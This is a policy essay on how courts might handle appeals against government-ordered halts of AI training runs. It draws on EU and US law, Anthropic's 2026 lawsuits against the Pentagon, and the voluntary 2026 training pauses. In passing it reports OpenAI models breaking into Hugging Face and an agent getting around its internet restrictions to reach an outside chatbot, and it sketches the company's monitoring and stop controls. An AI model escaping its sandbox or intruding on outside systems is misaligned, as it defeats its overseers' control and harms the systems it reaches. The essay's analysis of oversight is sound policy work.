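The AI Act is the EU law most likely to bring an AI developer before the president of the General Court. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. No challenge to an Article 93 measure was publicly known by early December, so what follows is a prediction based on the treaty and older cases.

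Companies can sue only over acts with binding legal effects. A court would very probably treat a formal request from the Commission to withdraw a model as binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might still begin by arguing that the request is voluntary and so cannot be challenged. A court would probably not treat a letter as binding if it only opened the dialogue that the AI Act provides for before a request.

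The provider would have two months to sue and would have to withdraw the model in the meantime unless the president intervened. It should be able to show a prima facie case, because experts disagree about how to test models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the provider could also attack the evaluation.

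Urgency would be harder to prove. Lost sales are financial harm, and a large developer could hardly claim that withdrawing one model in Europe would bankrupt it. It would have a better argument if customers moved their software to a competitor and would not come back. Even then, the Amazon order suggests that the court would give the law's purpose great weight when balancing the interests. Reducing the risk from powerful models is one of the AI Act's express aims, and such models would endanger the public more directly than a missing advertising archive would.

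A provider's best hope is probably a partial suspension. The provider might offer to withhold the model from the general public but continue serving a few vetted customers, or to disable one dangerous function. The president could accept that without deciding whether the Commission was right about the rest.

Article 93 does not cover training runs, but the procedure shows what an AI developer would face if drafters had an international tribunal apply the European test. The hypothetical developer would probably fail to show urgency, as it would at the ICJ, if the agreement let it claim its losses later.

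### The American test

US courts decide whether to grant a stay, or suspension order, using four factors that the Supreme Court set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while judges reviewed his deportation. The government argued that Congress had set a much stricter standard for such cases, but the Court held that the traditional four-factor test applied. It added that a stay is never a right, even for someone who might suffer irreparable harm without one.

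A US judge deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent. American courts apply a very similar test to preliminary injunctions, which district judges use to block government action early in a lawsuit.

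The first factor is stricter than the EU's first condition. A developer with a respectable but losing argcould meet the EU condition and fail the American one. The second factor, however, can be easier to meet in the US. American law also generally treats financial loss as reparable, but companies often cannot recover damages from the federal government, and unrecoverable losses may count as irreparable. The same loss of $20 million a day could therefore fail to establish urgency in an EU court but count as irreparable harm in a US court. If an AI agreement offered no compensation for wrongful halts, developers would find it much easier to show irreparable harm.

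### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

Two courts applied this test in 2026 in a dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had stopped buying Anthropic's Claude models and barred its contractors from using them in their work for the department. Anthropic could still train new models, so this was not a halt, but the courts had to decide how far to trust the government's claim that an AI company was a security risk. They reached opposite results.

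Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic and told his department to designate it a supply-chain risk.

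The department issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. One law, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may manipulate how a product works, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

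| Date in 2026 | Section 3252 designation and the wider ban | Designation under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | In force | In force |
| 26 March | California judge blocks them | In force |
| 8 April | Blocked | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay; in force |
| 27 August | California judge rules them unlawful | In force |
| 25 September | Still blocked | D.C. Circuit upholds it; in force |
| November | Government's appeal possible | In force; rehearing request pending |

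In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. The injunction restored the position before 27 February, but the department did not have to use Claude and could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The Northern District of California's August judgment, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), records that the government appealed against the injunction on 2 April but never sought an emergency stay of it. Later in April, the appeals court for the western states paused the appeal to wait for the Washington case, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

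In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's request for a stay. Their order of 8 April did not decide the first factor, who was likely to win. The judges wrote that the questions were "novel and difficult" and that they could refuse the stay without answering them.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses even if it won. But they described this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A stay would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want, during an active conflict, and the judges were reluctant to override the department on national security. They refused the stay but sped up the case, setting the hearing for 19 May.

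The courts ruled differently partly because they disagreed about how much relief would burden the government. Judge Lin's injunction blocked the designation but let the department stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement, so the burden was small. The Washington judges thought a stay would prolong the military's use of Claude. A solution like Judge Lin's would be harder to find for a training halt, because suspending the halt allows the training that the authority fears, unless inspectors can confine it to an isolated site.

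When Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the government asked her to delay the final order for seven days. She refused because the government had obeyed her injunction for five months without identifying any harm. Interim relief can test a claim of danger this way if the claimed harm would appear quickly and could be stopped. But without a halt, the hypothetical training run would finish well within five months.

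The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, 200 days after Anthropic sued. The judges had agreed to expedite the case, but the invented developer would still have lost $4 billion in that time. The majority wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, because restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the wider 2018 law did not require a bad motive, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms.

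The courts also differed on whether the government could act first and hear the company later. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing. In Washington, the majority held that the department could give notice afterwards. It also held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since made its case to the department without success. On that view, an AI authority could halt a training run without warning if it heard the developer promptly afterwards.

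On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. By then, the designation had been in force for eight months, so a win for Anthropic would come late.

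### Judging technical danger within weeks

The main weakness of the case-by-case rule is that the judge has to assess a technical danger very quickly. Anthropic's lawsuits show that a judge can sometimes catch a serious mistake in that time. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March.

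Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They explained that a deployed model does not change and that the company could not alter it or shut it down in the department's systems. They said Anthropic could only supply a new model, which the department would test before using. In the next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. By August the government had stopped defending the original claim.

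A central technical claim was shown to be wrong within a week. But the mistake was easy to find because it concerned who had access to a finished model, which the model's builders could explain. It is much harder to determine whether a half-trained model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two competent teams may test the same checkpoint and disagree, and neither can be sure what another 60 days of training would add. An AI authority staffed by engineers would also be less likely than a procurement official to misunderstand the basics.

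The Washington judges took longer over the technical question. In April they asked the parties to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. By September the majority had concluded that the department would always need newer versions and that Anthropic would shape how each one behaved. That is a sensible account of the technology, but it came almost six months after the stay was refused.

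Both judges in the majority had also shown in May that the opacity of AI mattered to them. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin gave the same fact much less weight, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Her point also applies to training halts, because every frontier model is hard to predict. If unpredictability were enough to keep a halt in force, judges would never lift one. The authority should have to show what is dangerous about the particular training run.

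Secrecy would make the judge's task even harder. A test that shows how a model breaks into a power grid also shows other people how to do it, and intelligence agencies may have supplied some of the evidence. The developer also has secrets to protect and would not want a rival's government to study its checkpoint. The Anthropic cases offer little guidance on secrecy because the government filed its whole administrative record in California on the public docket.

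American courts can read classified evidence without showing it to the other side, but they generally require the government to disclose the rest. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before a presidential order forced it to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must be able to examine the evidence. If they cannot share it with the person affected, they may have to provide a summary and take into account that the person could not challenge the evidence itself.

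Without disclosure, the mistake in Michael's memorandum might have gone uncorrected. A judge reading it alone would have had no reason to doubt that Anthropic could switch off its software remotely, as many software companies can. Courts sometimes accept a government's factual claims because no one contradicts them. In *Nken*, the Supreme Court reasoned that deportation was not always irreparable, partly because the government had assured it that people who won their cases could return. In 2012 the Justice Department told the Court that the government had no reliable practice of bringing them back.

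A court may also decide without the secret evidence. When ByteDance challenged an American law that would ban TikTok unless the company sold it, the government offered classified material. The Supreme Court ruled for the government on 17 January 2025, a week after the hearing, using only the public record. It could do so because the judges were willing to defer to Congress's prediction about what China might do with users' data. A tribunal reviewing an AI halt on an equally thin public record would have to either defer to the authority's predictions or lift the halt for lack of proof.

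Some courts have ways to test secret evidence. In British deportation cases involving national security, a lawyer with security clearance sees the evidence and argues for the person affected, but normally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. A lawyer alone could do little to challenge a disputed capability test, so the developer would also need a cleared engineer who could examine the prompts, scoring and raw results, and who knew the model well enough to spot an error. The engineer would have to stay away from the developer's other work for a while, because the test results might show how to make the next model more capable.

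The tribunal could also include people who understand the tests. Germany's Federal Patent Court has judges with scientific or engineering training who sit alongside lawyers. Similar judges on an AI tribunal could recognise a badly designed test without waiting for an expert's report. But even they could not predict what effect the remaining training would have, so the tribunal would still have to decide which side should bear that uncertainty.

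## Which mistake costs more: a wrongful halt or a wrongful release

American law has a more exact version of Leonard Hoffmann's advice to take the course with the lower risk of injustice. John Leubsdorf, a law professor, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that judges should use temporary orders to minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that a hurried decision can cause. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, turned the idea into a formula.

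In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) told judges to estimate the harm from each possible mistake, multiply it by the chance of making that mistake, and choose the option with the smaller result. In that case, a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and the distributor won an order keeping the contract in force until trial.

### The formula and a worked example

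Applied to an appeal against a training halt, the formula tells the judge to lift the halt if

**p × H(halt) > (1 − p) × H(release)**

Here p is the chance that the appellant wins, H(halt) is the irreparable harm from a wrongful halt, and H(release) is the irreparable harm from a wrongful release. H(halt) excludes any loss the developer can recover later. Posner also counts harm to outsiders on either side, so H(release) includes danger to the public, which EU and US judges also consider when they balance interests.

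In the invented case, a 90-day appeal costs the developer $1.8 billion. Suppose nobody will repay that money and the judge gives the appellant a 40 percent chance of winning. The expected cost of keeping the halt is then 0.4 × $1.8 billion, or $720 million. The appellant has a 60 percent chance of losing, so lifting the halt has the same expected cost if a wrongful release would cost $1.2 billion. If it would cost more, the halt should stay.

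A wrongful release would probably cost very little, with a small chance of costing an enormous amount. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. An expected cost of $1.2 billion corresponds to a probability of 0.012 percent, or about one in 8,300. If continuing the run would add more than that to the chance of catastrophe, the judge should keep the halt in force.

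This probability is the extra chance of catastrophe from letting this training run continue until the ruling, assuming the authority was right to stop it. It is much smaller than the chance that AI in general ends in disaster.

The table shows the break-even probability for other assumptions, still with a 90-day appeal.

| Appellant's chance of winning | Catastrophe costs $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
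|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 80% | 7.2% | 0.72% | 0.072% |
| 95% | 34% | 3.4% | 0.34% |

The strength of the appeal matters less than the size of the assumed loss. Doubling the appellant's chance of winning from 40 to 80 percent raises the break-even probability sixfold, but raising the assumed loss from $100 billion to $10 trillion lowers it a hundredfold. If continued training added a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, lifting the halt would be justified only if the judge were about 98 percent sure that the appellant would win.

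A longer appeal increases the harm from both a wrongful halt and a wrongful release. If H(release) stayed the same, a 30-day appeal would cut the break-even probability to 0.004 percent and a one-year appeal would raise it to about 0.05 percent. But H(release) also grows with time, because a later ruling leaves less of a released run to stop.

### Disputed numbers

Posner did not put numbers into his formula. The distributor had not tried to quantify its loss, and estimates of the value of its unsold staplers ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million. He concluded that the threatened loss "seems substantial", and the court upheld the order. He presented the formula as a summary of the standard tests and admitted that judges usually cannot quantify the factors.

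Other judges were unimpressed. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, decided the same year, Judge Hubert Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" and pointed out that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards. Critics objected that Posner's approach, which came with closer appellate review, took away most of the trial judge's usual discretion.

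The numbers are far more uncertain for AI than for staplers. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). President Trump believes such fears are overblown, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

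These are all views about AI as a whole, so a judge would have to estimate how much of the danger comes from one run. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 100 runs would be 0.1 percent each, about eight times the break-even figure in the example. Spread over 1,000 runs, it would be 0.01 percent each, just below the break-even figure. The judge's choice between 100 and 1,000 would therefore decide the case, and there is no good basis for that choice. An even split is also doubtful, because a run that has crossed a threshold is presumably riskier than most.

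The problem gets worse if the feared loss is extinction, because almost any value a judge puts on human survival is so large that even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs the developer's loss. The judge would then keep every halt in force, whether it rested on careful tests or careless ones. That may be the right result, but an agreement could reach it more simply by adopting the no-suspension rule, without involving a judge.

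Douglas Lichtman, a law professor, argued in 2003 that the formula takes too little account of how unsure judges are about the harms they compare. This objection is serious for a halt, because an authority could keep a halt in force by testing less. Suppose the authority knows so little about a model that the added risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.0001 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, some 40 times the break-even figure, so the judge keeps the halt. If thorough testing had shown a risk of 0.001 percent, the judge would have lifted it. To prevent this, an agreement could require the authority to show evidence of the added risk from the particular run, and let the judge disregard a wide range of guesses that better testing would have narrowed.

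Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz made a different criticism in 2005, arguing that courts should worry less about irreparable harm and more about getting both sides to behave efficiently while the case is pending, partly by making the applicant post a bond to cover the other side's loss. A bond could work in a dispute over a distribution contract, but no developer could post one for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

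The formula also equates the chance of winning with the chance that the model is harmless. An appellant might win because the agreement does not cover military runs, even though the model is as dangerous as the authority feared. Suppose the 40 percent chance of winning combines a 30 percent chance of winning on that argument and a 10 percent chance of winning because the tests were wrong. The model is then dangerous in 90 percent of cases rather than 60 percent, and the break-even probability falls from 0.012 to 0.008 percent.

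Whether a judge should make this correction depends on the formula's purpose. Leubsdorf wanted to protect legal rights, and a state has a right not to obey an order that the authority had no power to issue. Posner wanted to reduce harm, and a catastrophe does the same harm whoever had jurisdiction. For a dangerous model, Posner's view seems better, at least for the few weeks before the ruling, but a government negotiating the agreement may well insist on Leubsdorf's.

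### Irreversible harm from a halt

So far the example has treated a wrongful halt as a loss of money. Supporters of rapid AI development think the losses could be much larger and just as permanent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a halt delays such a cure, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and a successful appeal will not help them.

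Amodei also argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down. His company would lose money in a halt, but others share his concern about rivals. Trump, for example, told reporters in September that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

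How much of a lead a 90-day halt would erase depends on who has joined the agreement. If the halt does not bind China, the United States could lose nearly half of the seven-month lead that Finke estimates. If it binds both countries, they could lose only about an eighth of their lead over the closest outsider, which Scher and colleagues think would need a couple of years to catch up.

An outsider that took the lead might also build the dangerous model itself, in which case the halt would have contributed to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The formula can handle this if the judge puts a catastrophe on both sides. Let q be the chance that a wrongful release adds, and r the chance that a wrongful halt adds by helping an outsider. If the catastrophe is large enough, the developer's $1.8 billion becomes negligible and the judge should lift the halt only if

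**p × r > (1 − p) × q**

With p at 40 percent, the halt would have to add at least one and a half times as much risk as the release. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, so the judge doesn't have to decide how bad extinction would be. Comparing the two risks is still difficult, but the parties can offer evidence about them, such as how many chips the outsider has and how far behind its models are.

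For a 90-day halt under an agreement that includes both the United States and China, r is probably much smaller than q. r could be larger if one of them has refused to join, and that possibility is the best argument against keeping a halt in force during an appeal.

### What the pauses of 2026 show about the costs

AI companies stopped or delayed their own training several times in 2026 without orders from any outside authority. These pauses provide some evidence about the losses a halt causes and how much it slows the technology.

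OpenAI first paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

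The second pause began on 20 September, when an agent in a test environment got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but kept ChatGPT running. At the rate assumed in the invented case, 11 idle days would cost $220 million.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models.

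Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The essay contained other news, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that six weeks without pretraining is a disaster for a developer.

An imposed halt would probably cost more than these pauses did. A company pauses voluntarily when it thinks doing so is worthwhile, and it can choose a convenient time, give its chips other work and restart when it likes. The developer in the invented case could perhaps find other work for its chips, but it couldn't choose whether to stop, when to stop or when to restart. Its halt would also last twice as long as Anthropic's minimum delay and eight times as long as OpenAI's September pause.

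Evidence suggests that a delay by a single company achieves little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, and nothing stopped its rivals from training.

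If the same ratio held for the invented case, a 90-day halt on one developer would delay dangerous capabilities by four to six days, and presumably useful ones by about as much, since both come from the same progress. Patients would then wait perhaps a week longer for a new treatment rather than three months, which greatly weakens the argument about lost benefits.

The estimate also weakens one argument for the halt, because stopping one run does little to delay dangerous AI if rivals will soon reach the same capabilities. A halt on a single run therefore needs a more specific reason, such as a risk that the model will escape its test environment or be stolen.

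When a halt binds every developer, no rival can make the progress that a halted developer misses. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes the competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. A common halt eases this pressure. Halting ten runs costs ten times as much as halting one, but if the runs are equally dangerous, the break-even risk is still 0.012 percent per run because the number of possible catastrophes also rises tenfold.

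Even a shared halt on training might delay dangerous capabilities by less than its full length, since researchers could keep looking for better methods with the models they already had. Other estimates suggest that limits on research matter more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power for research to make models more capable. It estimates that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year the point at which AI research rapidly speeds itself up.

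All these figures are rough. Lifland, Larsen and Dean work at the same group, and nobody has been able to test their forecasts against events. The direction of the effect is more convincing than the number of days. If a halt stops one developer while its competitors carry on, both the lost benefits and the time gained will be small.

### Measures between a full halt and a full release

Several measures between leaving chips idle and allowing unrestricted training would reduce the harm from one mistake by more than they would increase the harm from the other. The table applies four of them to the invented case.

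| Measure | Idle days before the ruling | Position if the appellant wins on day 130 | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen checkpoint | 90 | 60 days of training left | The checkpoint, to theft; the developer, to delay |
| Training to a fixed point on day 55 | 75 | 45 days of training left | New abilities gained in 15 days; the model's actions during training |
| Training to the end, then sealed weights | 0 | Finished model available | Everything that happens before day 100; hidden copies |
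| Training to the end, then a ban on use | 0 | Finished model available | The same, and secret use of the model |

Any well-designed halt includes a frozen checkpoint, which preserves the developer's first 40 days of work, worth $800 million at the assumed rate. But a saved model can still lose its value. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided not to restart the run it stopped in September and planned a new one with more alignment training. A developer that wins its appeal would have less reason to discard its checkpoint, unless better methods had appeared in the meantime.

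**Training to a fixed point** would let the developer continue for a set period while inspectors watched. If the judge allowed training until day 55, a wrongful halt would cost $1.5 billion instead of $1.8 billion. If the appellant has a 40 percent chance of winning, the expected saving is $120 million. The extra 15 days are worth it only if they would add less than 0.002 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, assuming the authority was right. The judge would have to know a lot about the model to be confident that the added risk was that small.

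OpenAI's own precautions suggest what inspection this would need. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model use it monitors. After the September pause, the company introduced a central control that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that it also wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A judge could require such a document before allowing even a few days of training.

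Outside experts are starting to do this kind of work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment. But OpenAI chose these assessors and set the terms. Inspectors who report to a tribunal would need the power to stop the run without the developer's permission.

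**Sealed weights** are model parameters that nobody can use without permission. The developer and the authority could each hold one of the two keys needed to open the encrypted file. This works well for a checkpoint, because the chips are idle and nobody needs the file. It works less well if training continues, because the chips need access to the weights. The weights would stay unsealed until day 100, and someone could copy them before then.

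**A ban on use** would let the developer finish training the model but forbid anyone from releasing or using it until the ruling. The developer would lose only the 30 days between the end of training and the ruling. Companies sometimes impose a similar restriction on themselves. OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

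A ban on release is not enough if the developer can still use the model to improve the next one. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successor, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

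A ban on research use during a single appeal would therefore do the developer fairly little harm, but the authority would have difficulty enforcing it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a data centre is running an old model for customers or the new one for the developer's own researchers, and a developer that cheated would gain much more from a finished model than from a half-trained one.

The September incident shows a further weakness in any plan that lets training finish. OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot before the agent had been released. A model acts during reinforcement learning, often with software tools, so a ban on use cannot cover everything it does. OpenAI's system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, but even that quick response came after the agent had made contact.

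The measure should therefore depend on the danger the authority has found. If the authority fears that the finished model would help people make biological weapons, sealing the weights and banning use would remove much of the danger, and the developer could keep its chips running. If it fears that the model will break into other computers on its own, the danger also exists during training, and the judge should keep the chips off unless inspectors can show the site is isolated.

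## Whether appeals would be used to gain time

Either side may try to prolong an appeal. If filing an appeal lifts the halt, the appellant gains from delay because its developer keeps training. If the halt stays in force, the authority and the developer's rivals gain from delay instead. How well delay would work for either side depends on how long training runs take compared with appeals.

### Training runs and court cases

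AI companies seldom publish how long they train their largest models, so the best figures are estimates. The research group Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest at its release, and found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and use the improved versions. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

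The 100-day run in the invented case may therefore be short for a frontier model in late 2026. Smaller models take less time to train. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model well below the frontier, gives a pretraining time of about 23 days on up to 512 chips, and roughly 18 more days for the later stages.

EU court cases take much longer. According to *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), competition cases decided by judgment took an average of 32.5 months in 2025. Most actions to annul an EU decision fall into a broader category that averaged 23.4 months, if a batch of 404 nearly identical pension cases is counted as one case. A company can ask for a faster procedure, but the General Court granted only 11 such requests and refused 85 between 2021 and 2025. The loser can then appeal to the Court of Justice,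 where cases of all kinds took an average of 16.7 months in 2025, according to *Judicial statistics 2025* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

The United States complained that the WTO's Appellate Body kept missing its 90-day deadline. Since that body stopped working, some governments have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) describes two of these cases. The appeal about Colombian duties on frozen fries took 74 days from filing to award, and the one about Turkish rules on medicines took about 90.

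The table compares these times with three training runs, each halted 40 percent of the way through, as in the invented case.

| Length of appeal | 23-day run, 14 days left | 100-day run, 60 days left | Nine-month run, 164 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO arbitration, 74 to 90 days | Run ends first | Run ends first | Ruling comes first |
| EU fast track, about 8 months (ByteDance) | Run ends first | Run ends first | Run ends first |
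| EU annulment action, about 23 months | Run ends first | Run ends first | Run ends first |
| WTO Appellate Body since December 2019 | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling |

If an appeal lifts the halt, the ruling comes before training ends only if the run is among the longest and the appeal among the quickest. Even a 90-day appeal ends before a nine-month run only if the authority orders the halt in the first six months. But a model is more likely to cross a capability threshold late in training, when it is most capable. The WTO arbitrators also decide only points of law, so a tribunal that had to re-examine an AI model's tests would probably need more than 90 days.

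### What a hopeless appeal is worth

Let p be the appellant's chance of winning, W what a win is worth to it, L what it keeps if it loses, and C the cost of the appeal. Filing pays if

**p × W + (1 − p) × L > C**

If the halt stays in force during the appeal, an appellant who loses gains nothing from the delay. If filing lifts the halt, even a losing appellant gains the value of the training done in the meantime and of any use of the finished model. When that value exceeds the cost of appealing, an appellant has reason to file even with no chance of winning.

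In the invented case, automatic suspension of the halt lets the developer finish on day 100 and use the model until the tribunal rules on day 130. Suppose those 30 days are worth $300 million and the appeal costs $20 million, as much as one idle day. A hopeless appeal leaves the developer and its government $280 million better off. If they drag out the case until day 220, the developer has the model for 120 days, worth $1.2 billion at the same rate. Even after losing, it keeps whatever its researchers learned and any copy that inspectors fail to find.

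If the halt stays in force, the same hopeless appeal loses $20 million. But this would deter few weak appeals. If a win is worth $5 billion, even a 1 percent chance of winning is worth $50 million, so filing still pays. Keeping the halt in force mainly prevents weak appeals from being used to gain training time.

A government might also hold back because it expects to be on the other side next time and to want a rival's halt to bind. Pahis points out that WTO members have a similar reason to want a fair appeals system before any dispute begins. Their interests diverge once they are in a dispute, however, and the last seven years of WTO appeals give some idea of which motive is stronger.

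### Appeals to a court that cannot sit

The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked every new appointment, leaving it without the three members it needs for a case. Panels still decide disputes, but a losing government can block a panel's report indefinitely by appealing to the empty body, a tactic trade lawyers call "appealing into the void".

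Panels issued 25 reports between 2020 and 2022, and governments appealed 18 of them to the empty body, by Pahis's count. The United States filed eight of these appeals and India three. China, the EU, Indonesia, Morocco, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and South Korea filed one each. In 17 of the 18 cases, the government that appealed was the one whose trade measure had been challenged. The exception was China, which had lost a complaint about American restrictions on solar panels.

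Later totals vary. The Japan Times (2023) reported 29 unresolved cases by October 2023, and Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* cites a WTO figure of 32 rulings by April 2025. The Hinrich Foundation (2025), which studies trade policy, counted only 22 that August. Some totals probably include appeals that were already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped working.

Governments were still filing appeals in 2026 that no one could hear. After a World Trade Organization panel ruled for China on tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty, Third World Network reported.

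These appeals are not all evidence of bad faith, because governments appealed most panel reports even when the Appellate Body was working. *Busier than ever* (2018) put the average at 68 percent, and the rate was higher in the body's last years. In a more useful comparison, Pahis found that one of the parties appealed in 18 of the 22 disputes where an appeal would go to the empty body, while the respondent appealed in two of the five where the parties had agreed to arbitration.

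That gap suggests that governments appeal more readily when an appeal blocks the ruling. But five disputes is a very small sample, and governments that agree to arbitration may be more willing to accept a loss anyway. The motive for appealing matters less for a training halt because, if filing lifts the halt, an appeal made in good faith gives the developer as much time as one filed only to delay.

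### What happened to the trade disputes

Most of the appeals to the empty body have joined the queue, but some disputes ended in other ways. Morocco had appealed a ruling against its duty on Turkish steel. WITA's *The WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2019) reports that Morocco withdrew the appeal in December 2019, saying that the duty had ended in September. This is the closest parallel to a training run that finishes during an appeal, because the duty ended before the appeal did.

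Some governments negotiated. Thailand and the Philippines brought in a facilitator to help settle a long dispute over cigarettes. Others accepted a loss without appealing, as in disputes over EU steel tariffs and Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados, although in both cases the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal.

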